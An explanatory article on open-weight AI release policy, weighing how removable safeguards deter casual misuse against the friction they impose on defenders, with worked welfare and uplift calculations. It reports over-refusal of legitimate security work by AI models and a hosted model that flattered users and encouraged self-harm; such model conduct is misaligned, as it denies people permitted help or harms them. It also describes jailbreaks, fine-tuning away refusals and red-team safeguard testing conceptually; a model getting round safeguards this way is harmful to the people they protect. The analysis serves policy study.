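# Deterrence and friction from safeguards in models of open-weight AI misuse

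## What do deterrence and friction mean once model weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, although people often call such models "open source". A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it only through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can monitor how they use it and ban accounts.

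Open-weight and closed models usually come with default safeguards, the protections in place when a developer first releases a model. One standard safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the right skills can cheaply remove this training from an open-weight model, but safeguards may still deter potential misusers who lack those skills or wouldn't bother. Safeguards also create friction by getting in the way of people with good reasons for asking. Anyone making decisions about a model's release has to weigh deterrence against friction, and neither is easy to measure.

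### What a developer gives up on release

The provider of a hosted model handles every request, so it can look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what changes once the weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, however, was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from the sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further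 on new examples) to get past the refusals, and that the company could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access.

Later fixes suffer too. A developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

Some control remains after the weights are public. Many people run open-weight models through specialised hosting firms, which know what they are serving, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers could arrange some monitoring with these firms. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a legal takedown request would work. Sites such as Hugging Face can also stop offering a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, even though a motivated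 one will find a copy elsewhere. Some releases have no such site to ask, as when the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Users can also get around the safeguards on hosted models. They share "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, and some providers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to remove the refusals. Unlike with public weights, a provider who notices can respond.

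### Whom a removable barrier stops

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the main attempt to quantify these effects, models release decisions and divides misusers into two groups. A sophisticated adversary has the skill and resources to remove safeguards or obtain another capable model. Commey's examples are state agencies, organised criminal groups and well-funded competitors, which might steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release. An opportunistic misuser would misuse a model if it were easy, but has little skill, time or commitment.

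In Commey's model, default safeguards have no effect on sophisticated adversaries, who remove them. The safeguards reduce only opportunistic misuse, and the deterred share, δ, is the fraction of that misuse they prevent, from 0 to 1. If opportunistic misusers would have caused 200 harmful incidents without safeguards but cause 80 with them, δ is 0.6. Total harm does not necessarily fall by 60%. If a few capable groups cause most of the damage, total harm may fall only slightly even when δ is high.

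The same barrier can stop one person and not another, mostly because people differ in how much they will tolerate. A would-be misuser's time budget is the time they are willing to spend before giving up. An extra day of work will hardly matter to a team that has set aside three months for an intrusion, but it might deter someone with a grudge and a free evening.

Researchers who work on safeguards broadly share this view. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says the filters that developers ship alongside open weights are trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated actors. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but worry about highly motivated users. Both sources offer expert judgements without figures.

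Dividing potential misusers into two groups is crude. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses four groups, from ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams to actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead scores potential misusers on six attributes, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, money and time horizon. This seems more realistic, because a given safeguard may stop a trained biologist who cannot program but not a programmer who knows no biology, or the reverse.

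The groups also affect each other, which is a bigger problem for the deterrence argument than the crudeness of the categories. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users do not need to remove safeguards themselves. A capable team can remove them once and post the resulting "stripped copy" for everyone. Where one is available, the opportunistic misuser no longer needs the skill to modify a model, only the effort to find and run the copy.

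### Four ways a safeguard can reduce harm

"Preventing misuse" can mean several things. The simplest is that fewer people try. A lock can make a thief pass over a bicycle without testing how strong the lock is. Similarly, someone who hears that a model refuses a certain kind of request may never try the model.

A safeguard can also make more attempts fail. Someone who finds a bank card and tries to guess the PIN usually gets no money. Similarly, a user might spend an evening rewording a request to an AI model and get only refusals, or an answer that turns out to be useless.

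Delaying misuse can also be useful, provided somebody uses the time. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute argues that because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have time to prepare before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. Delay can also prevent misuse entirely when it exceeds the time a person is willing to spend, as when a two-hour detour stops someone who would have quit after twenty minutes.

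Finally, a safeguard can reduce the damage from a successful attack, even if it doesn't prevent the attack. Limiting a model's capabilities works this way. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If the reduction holds, an attacker who removes every refusal will still have a weaker hacking tool.

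Durable safeguards are meant to survive modification of the weights, but it is uncertain whether they do. The leading candidate is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to restore. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found this more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Results vary with the subject and the execution. Casper and colleagues cite good results for biological hazards, but also a test in which one version of the method did not work on gpt-oss. They doubt that the method suits hacking, where offensive and defensive knowledge overlap heavily. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can also give the model the missing information through a search tool.

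Commey's model represents all of these effects with a single parameter, δ, which reduces the harm from opportunistic misuse by a constant proportion. This works well enough for fewer attempts, fewer successes and smaller damage, but not for delay, because a misuser who succeeds a month late has been neither stopped nor left unaffected. Counting attempts can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. The people who give up first are probably the least capable, and many of them would have failed anyway, so a safeguard could halve the number of attempts but reduce actual harm by much less.

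### Two meanings of "friction"

Criminologists who study opportunity assume that offenders prefer targets that offer a high reward for little effort and risk. They see friction as a burden on the offender, so they consider more of it better.

In Commey's model, friction (f) is the burden that safeguards place on legitimate defensive work. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software asks an AI model to write a test attack against her own code, and it refuses. She does without the test or loses an hour finding another tool, and the software ends up a little less secure. f is the total of such losses as a fraction of the AI model's defensive value, so when f is 0.1, defenders get 90% of the protection that an unrestricted version would have given them. f doesn't include burdens on other legitimate uses, such as a novelist being refused help with a poisoning scene.

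The two are easy to confuse, partly because Commey sometimes uses "friction" for both, as in the claim that minimally restricted weights reduce friction "for legitimate and malicious users alike". It therefore helps to name them separately. Evasion effort is the extra time, money or skill that a misuser needs because safeguards are present. Legitimate-use friction is the fraction of a model's defensive value that legitimate users lose because of those safeguards.

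The same refusal can produce both deterrence and friction, but not necessarily in equal measure. A model that refuses every question containing the word "exploit" seriously hinders a security team but does nothing to stop an attacker who has already found a copy with the safeguards removed. A safeguard that blocks only a few plainly criminal requests might barely affect defenders and still deter a casual misuser. High friction (f) is therefore not evidence of high deterrence (δ), and Commey recommends measuring them separately.

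### Marginal risk and the model next door

How much a safeguard matters also depends on what else is available. Kapoor and colleagues, who did the most to establish this approach, define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An open-weight model that explains how a virus spreads adds no marginal risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

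Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete.

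They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models can be tuned to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, a non-expert can use it.

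The first assessment dates from early 2024 and would need redoing today. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw is a different task from building an attack from a published fix, but the older assessment plainly did not account for tools like this.

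The same comparison applies to safeguards. A substitute is another model or tool that gives an actor an adequate version of the same capability. If an equally capable, unrestricted model is already free to download, a misuser refused by the new model can use that substitute instead. Neither the release nor its safeguards then change the risk much, but the safeguards still create friction for the new model's legitimate users.

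OpenAI ran this kind of check before releasing gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and compared the result with existing open models as released. On most of the tests, at least one existing model nearly matched the fine-tuned one. This is decent evidence that the release did not much advance what open models could do in biology. It is weaker evidence about whether the release helped novices, who may not know which existing model to use or how to get it running.

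How much a new release's safeguards can deter misuse depends on whether the substitute is adequate, and for whom. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may be bad at carrying out an intrusion, as Commey notes, so it can replace a new release only for the first task. Access to the substitute also differs. A foreign intelligence service that has stolen a model already has a substitute, and withholding a similar model from the public does not remove that capability. An opportunistic misuser can't use the stolen copy and may have no other route to the capability. The new release could supply nearly all of what that person needs, so there is still misuse for its safeguards to deter.

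One weakness of marginal risk as a guide to policy is that the baseline keeps moving. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so a fair comparison made in spring may be out of date by autumn. Each new open release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA, which adopted the marginal approach for its own report on open weights, added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

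## How does a release model weigh deterrence against friction?

A developer with a finished AI model can keep it on its own servers, give it to defenders before anyone else, or publish the weights with or without default safeguards. Commey compares these options in one calculation with more than twenty inputs, including the deterred share δ and legitimate-use friction f. Commey takes the view of a social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses, not just the developer's profit.

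### Four policies and three groups

The planner chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people use the AI model only through the developer's servers or some other gate.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later, with default safeguards.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with default safeguards.
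- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with almost no safeguards.

Sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders all respond to the release decision. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

Withholding an AI model doesn't keep everyone from the capability forever, because some people will find a substitute. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding one per unit of time. In the baseline, the paper's starting set of values, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. Withholding therefore delays defenders longer than the adversaries it is aimed at. This result, the paper's main theoretical point, holds whenever adversaries find substitutes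 faster than defenders do.

The same reasoning gives each group's gain from a release. Suppose a model has usefulness q to a group that finds substitutes at rate λ. After t years, a release has added q × e^(−λt) to what the group could expect to have anyway, where e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. After one year at baseline rates, the release has added 39% of the model's usefulness for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders. Opportunistic misusers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is near zero and they gain nearly 100%, which is why the results depend so much on δ.

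### Adding up benefits and harms

The welfare of a policy r is

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

The formula adds up benefits minus harms over all future time, giving later periods less weight, and then subtracts a one-off loss. The benefits b_r include privacy, competition, local control and the ability to audit a model. The one-off loss I_r covers the expected damage from being unable to recall published weights, beyond the ordinary misuse already counted in H_r. The baseline discount rate ρ is steep, at 0.35 a year. A benefit a year from now counts for about 70% of the same benefit today, and one unit a year forever is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.9 units. The units are arbitrary and don't represent dollars, incidents or lives.

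Harm has two parts:

H_r(t) = E[h(Δ_r(t))] + m_r

The first part depends on Δ_r, the capability gap between sophisticated adversaries and defenders. The function h makes a wide gap disproportionately worse than a narrow one, and E means the expected value, since nobody knows in advance when each side will find a substitute. The gap grows by q_S when adversaries obtain the capability and shrinks by q_D + ηn_r when defenders obtain it, where q_D is the direct help that the AI model gives to defenders and ηn_r is the protection that comes from many different people taking part, each with their own code to look after. The second part, m_r, is the harm from opportunistic misuse.

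In this calculation, safeguards cut opportunistic misuse from m_O to (1 − δ)m_O and multiply the defensive term by (1 − f). At baseline values, opportunistic misuse falls from 0.62 to 0.24 and defensive capability falls from 1.50 to about 1.31. Sophisticated adversaries get the full q_S with or without safeguards, because Commey assumes they remove them.

### Safeguards compared with no safeguards

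To get a formula that can be solved by hand, Commey replaces the curved function h with a straight line. Each unit of adversary capability then adds α to yearly harm, and each unit of defensive capability removes β. Once the weights are public, yearly harm is

- with safeguards: h̄ + αq_S − β(1 − f)d_O + (1 − δ)m_O
- without safeguards: h̄ + αq_S − βd_O + m_O

where h̄ is background harm and d_O is the defenders' total capability, q_D + ηn, under open release. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves δm_O − βfd_O, which is the misuse deterred minus the protection lost. The sophisticated adversaries' term αq_S appears in both lines and cancels. However much damage these adversaries do, it has no bearing on whether to include safeguards in an open release, though it matters a great deal to whether to release at all.

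Two steps remain. Safeguards also change the general benefits, from b_O to b_G, and all of these yearly amounts must be divided by ρ to give a total over time. Then the difference in one-off losses goes in:

W(safeguarded) − W(minimally restricted) = [δm_O − βfd_O + b_G − b_O]/ρ + I_O − I_G

Safeguards are worth having when the right-hand side is positive.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
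| δ | share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| m_O | yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 |
| f | share of defensive value lost to safeguards | 0.13 |
| d_O | defensive capability under open release, 0.95 + 0.55 | 1.50 |
| β | harm removed per unit of defensive capability | none given |
| b_G, b_O | yearly general benefits with and without safeguards | 0.34, 0.40 |
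| ρ | discount rate per year | 0.35 |
| I_O − I_G | extra one-off loss from releasing without safeguards, 0.52 − 0.38 | 0.14 |

It is a coincidence that δ and m_O are both 0.62.

Commey doesn't put numbers into this formula, so the worked example here is this reference's calculation. The baseline belongs to the curved version of the model and has no value for β, so the example assumes β = 1, meaning that a unit of defensive capability removes one unit of harm a year.

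The misuse deterred is then 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 a year. The protection lost is 1 × 0.13 × 1.50 = 0.195 a year, and the general benefits lost are 0.06. That leaves a net gain of 0.129 a year, which is worth 0.37 over all future time at a discount rate of 0.35. Adding the 0.14 difference in one-off losses brings the total to about 0.51 in favour of safeguards.

Setting the total to zero and solving for δ gives the break-even point:

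break-even δ = [βfd_O + (b_O − b_G) − ρ(I_O − I_G)]/m_O = (0.195 + 0.06 − 0.049)/0.62 ≈ 0.33

With these numbers, removable safeguards are worth including if they deter at least a third of opportunistic misuse. That threshold is modest, but it depends heavily on the other inputs. If β is 0.5, the break-even δ falls to about 0.175. If β is 2, it rises to about 0.65, and the baseline safeguards narrowly fail because their δ is 0.62. With β back at 1, the break-even δ is 0.11 if friction is 0.04, but rises to 0.62, equal to the baseline δ, if friction is 0.25.

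If m_O, the amount of opportunistic misuse, is below about 0.21, the friction from safeguards outweighs their benefit even if they deter every opportunistic misuser, because there is too little misuse to prevent.

The 0.14 is somewhat doubtful because it is based on the assumption that safeguards reduce the permanent damage from a release as well as deterring misuse. But nobody can recall a copy with its safeguards removed either. Without this assumption, safeguards still come out ahead by 0.37, and the break-even δ rises to 0.41.

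### When withholding is also an option

The full version restores the curved harm function and compares all four policies. At the baseline, Commey gets these welfare scores, where a less negative score is better:

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 |

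The defender-first window does well partly because the baseline assumes that the selected defenders are quick, needing about five months on average to turn access into working protection. By Commey's formula, that gives them a 72% chance of finishing before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. With slower defenders and faster adversaries, the window can be nearly useless. In one of the paper's examples, a full year of exclusive access gives defenders only an 11% chance. The 1.72-year figure is close to the calculation's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

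Safeguards beat minimal restriction by 0.84 on the curve, compared with 0.51 in the straight-line version. The difference comes from friction. Under open release at the baseline, defenders are ahead of sophisticated adversaries, so a small loss of defensive capability does less damage than it would if they were behind. The penalty from friction is about 0.08 a year, as if β were 0.4. The break-even δ between the two open policies drops to about 0.14.

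Comparing safeguards only with no safeguards, though, makes δ look less important than it is. The developer could also withhold the model, and δ affects that choice as well. Rerunning Commey's formulas with different values of δ, and everything else at the baseline, gives the following thresholds (again this reference's own calculation):

- Below a δ of about 0.18, controlled access is best.
- Between about 0.18 and 0.68, the defender-first window is best.
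- Above about 0.68, immediate release with safeguards is best.

If a defender-first window were impractical, the best option in the model would change from controlled access to safeguarded release once safeguards deterred about 42% of casual misuse. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about publishing the weights if one believes that safeguards deter 30% of casual misuse and the other believes 60%.

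δ also affects the argument that withholding is futile because adversaries will get the capability anyway. In the straight-line version, Commey proves that if open release and controlled access ever change places as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, they do so at a single speed. With α and β both set to 1, and the baseline δ of 0.62, safeguarded release wins if sophisticated adversaries would need less than about 2.6 years on average to find a substitute. With δ at zero, it wins only if they would need less than about five months. The futility argument is much weaker when a release also brings in a crowd of casual misusers whom nothing deters.

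### How the winner depends on the chosen ranges

The 0.62 and the 0.13 are not based on data, and neither are the ranges over which the paper varies its inputs. Commey calls the baseline values illustrative assumptions, and lists the harm from attackers who could not act without easy public access as one of the quantities that nobody has measured.

Commey tested how much the assumptions matter by running the calculation for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across each input's range. δ ran from 0.30 to 0.85 and f from 0.04 to 0.25. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

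These percentages are easy to misread. They don't mean that safeguarded release has a 43.6% chance of being the right policy. They describe how much of a space that the analyst drew belongs to each policy, and a differently drawn space gives different percentages. The paper shows this by repeating the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for all thirteen inputs:

| Ranges | δ | f | Controlled access wins | Minimally restricted weights win |
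|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.40–0.78 | 0.07–0.20 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Reference | 0.30–0.85 | 0.04–0.25 | 18.3% | 6.8% |
| Wide | 0.10–0.95 | 0.00–0.35 | 32.3% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded open weights are most often the best policy in all three versions, but in the wide version their share is 33.4%, barely ahead of controlled access. Withholding is the best policy more often when the analyst is less sure about the inputs.

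Within the reference ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse (m_O) has one of the largest effects. Controlled access wins 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the m_O range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes, which gives the paper its title, matters less. Controlled access wins 25.3% of combinations where adversaries are slowest and 12.9% where they are fastest. The assumed general benefits of openness matter more than adversaries' speed. As these benefits increase, the share of combinations that controlled access wins falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Safeguarded release wins 26.8% of combinations when broad participation provides little protection and 60.4% when it provides a lot.

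Of the two safeguard inputs, uncertainty about δ matters more. With the other inputs at baseline, moving δ from the bottom to the top of its reference range raises the welfare of safeguarded release by 0.97, while moving f across its whole range changes it by 0.40. The typical gap between the best policy and the runner-up in the 2,048 combinations was 0.227, so a plausible error in either input could change which policy is best.

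The discount rate, the curve of the harm function and the reach of each policy stay fixed across all 2,048 combinations. The general benefits of the policies can all grow or shrink together, but their order can't change. Commey identifies this fixed order as the most consequential structural assumption. It means that none of the combinations represents the view that controlled access brings larger general benefits than open release.

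### One deterred share for every misuser

δ is the same for every kind of misuse and in every future year, even though deterrence may weaken as stripped copies spread.

Even at a single moment, δ is an average over people who respond to safeguards very differently. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the harm that idle experimenters would do and 34% of the harm that persistent amateurs would do. If the two groups would do equal harm, δ is 0.62, the baseline value. If persistent amateurs would do four-fifths of the harm, δ falls to about 0.45, even though the AI model and its safeguards are the same.

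An estimate of δ therefore means little without a description of the would-be misusers. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down their assumptions about adversaries before testing, much as medical researchers preregister a trial's analysis plan. This would stop a developer from testing safeguards on people who give up easily and then applying the result to more persistent people.

A single δ also combines very different harms. Safeguards might deter most people who want to make a fake nude of a classmate but hardly anyone who wants to write phishing emails, or the reverse. For a decision about one release, it would be safer to estimate δ and m_O separately for each kind of misuse and add up the products. The formula allows this because the term δm_O can be a sum.

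### Free removal for sophisticated adversaries

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove safeguards at no cost. This is reasonable for refusal training, but if removal has any cost, safeguards are worth slightly more than the formula implies.

The paper has an extension that separates the publication of weights from the moment when each group can use them effectively. But it applies the same delay to adversaries under both open policies, so it can't represent safeguards that take time to strip. In this extension, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only when defenders start using the published weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

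The assumption fits durable safeguards less well, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If these work, they lower q_S, so the adversaries' term no longer cancels and the comparison gains a term for the capability that adversaries never get. With α at 1, a 10% cut in q_S would be worth 0.11 a year, more than half of the loss from friction in the worked example. But leaving out the same material could also lower q_D, the direct help to defenders, especially in hacking. The formula includes neither effect, so a developer who uses it to assess a durable safeguard would have to add both.

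Some actors are also hard to assign to either group, such as an organised fraud gang with money but no machine-learning staff. The formula counts the gang's harm either in αq_S, where default safeguards prevent none of it, or in m_O, where they prevent 62%. If a few such groups cause much of the damage, their classification could determine the result.

### Can a developer raise δ without raising f?

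The 2,048 combinations vary deterrence (δ) and friction (f) independently, so high δ is paired with low f as often as with high f. If stronger deterrence always brings more friction, many of those combinations describe safeguards that nobody can build.

One piece of evidence supports treating deterrence and friction as unrelated. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Across the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, effectively zero. On one of the tests, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while a small DeepSeek model refused almost no harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to nearly 30% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%. Airavata, an Indian model,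 refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones.

The result is not conclusive, though. The prompts mostly concerned hate speech and other sensitive topics, while f concerns security work. The second rate counts unsafe answers in a test rather than successful misuse, so it only roughly approximates δ. The comparison is also between models from different developers, and skilled developers may do better on both measures. That could hide a trade-off that each developer faces when tightening its own model's safeguards.

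There are signs of such a trade-off. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares add-on defences across several models. One, Self-Paraphrase, refused the fewest harmless prompts but was less effective at blocking harmful ones. Other defences, such as the filter LlamaGuard, struck a better balance, so the trade-off wasn't rigid. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Safety training shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse in response to everything those requests have in common, including wording that is harmless in itself. They also report a training method that accounts for this and improves the balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

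Deterrence and friction are probably hardest to separate in security work, because defenders have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of 2,390 legitimate requests from a student cyber-defence competition. Hugging Face's security team met similar refusals from hosted models while investigating a break-in in July 2026. The 12.2% is close to the baseline f of 0.13, but a refusal rate can't be used directly as f, because a refused defender may lose a minute rewording the request or may lose the whole task.

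If deterrence and friction rise together, a developer can use the formula to judge whether slightly stricter safeguards are worthwhile. At baseline values with β = 1, and ignoring any change in general benefits or one-off losses, they are worthwhile only if deterrence (δ) rises by at least βd_O/m_O = 1.50/0.62, or about 2.4 percentage points, for each extra percentage point of defensive value lost to friction. A set of safeguards can therefore be well above break-even as a whole and still include restrictions that do more harm than good.

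### Two other models of release

Commey is unusual in including deterrence and friction. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a game in which a laboratory commits to a policy, and a defender and an adversary then respond. The laboratory's only choice is how long to give the defender exclusive access. The defender must find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the patch. The defender therefore gains little if both sides get a better AI model at the same time, but benefits from a period when it has the new model and the adversary still has the previous one. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the paper calculates an ideal head start of 24 weeks, which would lower attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate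 public release to 0.27.

This game has no equivalent of δ or f. Its only adversary seeks to do as much damage as possible and gets the new model's full capability once the window closes, so there is no weakly motivated adversary to deter. Landolt and colleagues mention security guardrails as a possible extension. Their adversary also can't find a substitute during the window, whereas in Commey's version substitution is the main threat to a head start. Their game may therefore overstate the value of a head start when comparable models are available elsewhere.

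Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, instead study when a developer in a race with others would open its model for its own advantage. The developer gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, but its rivals can learn from what it publishes. Developers who are behind have more reason to open their models, because they gain help without much strengthening the leaders. The paper also uses δ, but for the progress that a developer gains from the community by opening its model. The game has no misusers and defines social welfare as total scientific progress, so within it, opening a model can't cause harm that safeguards could reduce.

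## How does extra effort turn into less misuse?

Commey's model takes the deterred share δ as an input and has no mechanism that produces it. One explanation is that safeguards make misuse take longer, and some people give up before they finish.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a calculation on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. This one is for an imaginary developer who wants to show that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a set threshold. The developer pays people to get past the safeguards, records how long they take, and feeds the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would have happened anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this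 approach as the missing step between testing safeguards and deciding whether to deploy.

### From a safeguard test to a risk estimate

The test starts with a list of harmful requests that experts consider typical of one route to harm. A red team (people hired to attack the system) tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards) and plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. This gives E(r), the total time a person needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. Some people are faster than others, so E(r) is a random variable.

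Account bans would disrupt the test, because testers would spend their time opening new accounts. Instead of banning them, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to defeat the identity checks.

The uplift model needs several other inputs, which mostly come from expert judgement and tests of the assistant's capabilities:

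- **a**, the expected number of attempts a year
- **D**, the expected damage from each successful attempt
- **T**, the time budget, with probability density f_T(t)
- **p_none(t)**, the chance of success after spending time t without the assistant
- **p_pre(t)**, the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
- **Q**, the number of harmful requests a person makes per unit of time when nothing gets in the way

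The model covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An effort counts as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The yearly risk in any of these situations is

R = aD ∫₀^∞ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across people with different time budgets. If there are 100 attempts a year, the average chance is 2%, and each success does $10 million of damage, R is $20 million. The assistant's uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

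The paper's Equation 2, for the risk with no assistant, mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This would make having no assistant as dangerous as having one without safeguards, so a safeguarded assistant could never add any risk. The equation should evidently use p_none, which the paper defines but leaves out of its equations.

Safeguards enter through a shift in time:

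p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, making r requests at a rate of Q takes a time of r/Q. Safeguards add the time spent evading them, so the misuser takes longer to reach the same chance of success. Suppose someone makes three requests a day and, without safeguards, would need 60 requests, or 20 days, to have a 5% chance. If evasion adds half a day per request, the 60 requests take 30 more days. This person then reaches the 5% chance on day 50, if they are still trying.

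### Paying once for open weights

Clymer and colleagues wrote the model for hosted systems, where a misuser may have to get past the safeguards again with every request. The developer can patch a method that worked before or close the account. Misuse that takes many requests is therefore slower than misuse that takes a few, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few.

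Its authors do not cover open weights, but the model needs only a small change. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model pays for this once, and afterwards every request goes through. E(r) becomes a constant, c, and the shift becomes

p_post(t) = p_pre(t − c)

for t greater than c. It makes no difference whether the project needs 60 requests or 6,000. Time spent on downloading the model and getting it to run doesn't belong in c, because an unrestricted model would need that too.

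A misuser with an open-weight model can also leave the safeguards in place and use jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes 20 minutes per request and removing the safeguards takes ten hours, jailbreaks are quicker for anyone with fewer than 30 requests. So c is the most effort that evasion requires, and a person who wants one answer may need much less.

A developer who hosts the model can also recover when its safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the assistant answer everything as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises gradually because the novices' projects take weeks or months. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. A developer who has published the weights can't do either for the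 copies people already have, so the higher risk would remain.

### A worked example

Estimating the share of people that c deters requires a guess about how much time people have. A convenient guess is the exponential distribution, in which many people have little time and a few have a lot. If the mean is 100 hours, 63% of people have less than 100 hours and 5% have more than 300.

Call the mean M, and suppose that success takes a fixed number of hours, H. Without safeguards, the share of people with enough time is e^(−H/M). With safeguards they need H + c hours, and the share is e^(−(H+c)/M). Dividing the second by the first leaves e^(−c/M), so safeguards cut the number of successes by

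1 − e^(−c/M)

H cancels out because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that however long people have been at work, the same fraction of those remaining gives up in the next hour. The barrier therefore removes the same fraction whether the task itself takes five hours or five hundred. Replacing the fixed number of hours with any other success curve in the risk integral gives the same reduction, provided nobody can succeed before removing the safeguards.

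The table shows the reduction in successes for different average budgets and barriers.

| Average time budget (M) | Half-hour barrier | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 hours | 5% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 100 hours | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

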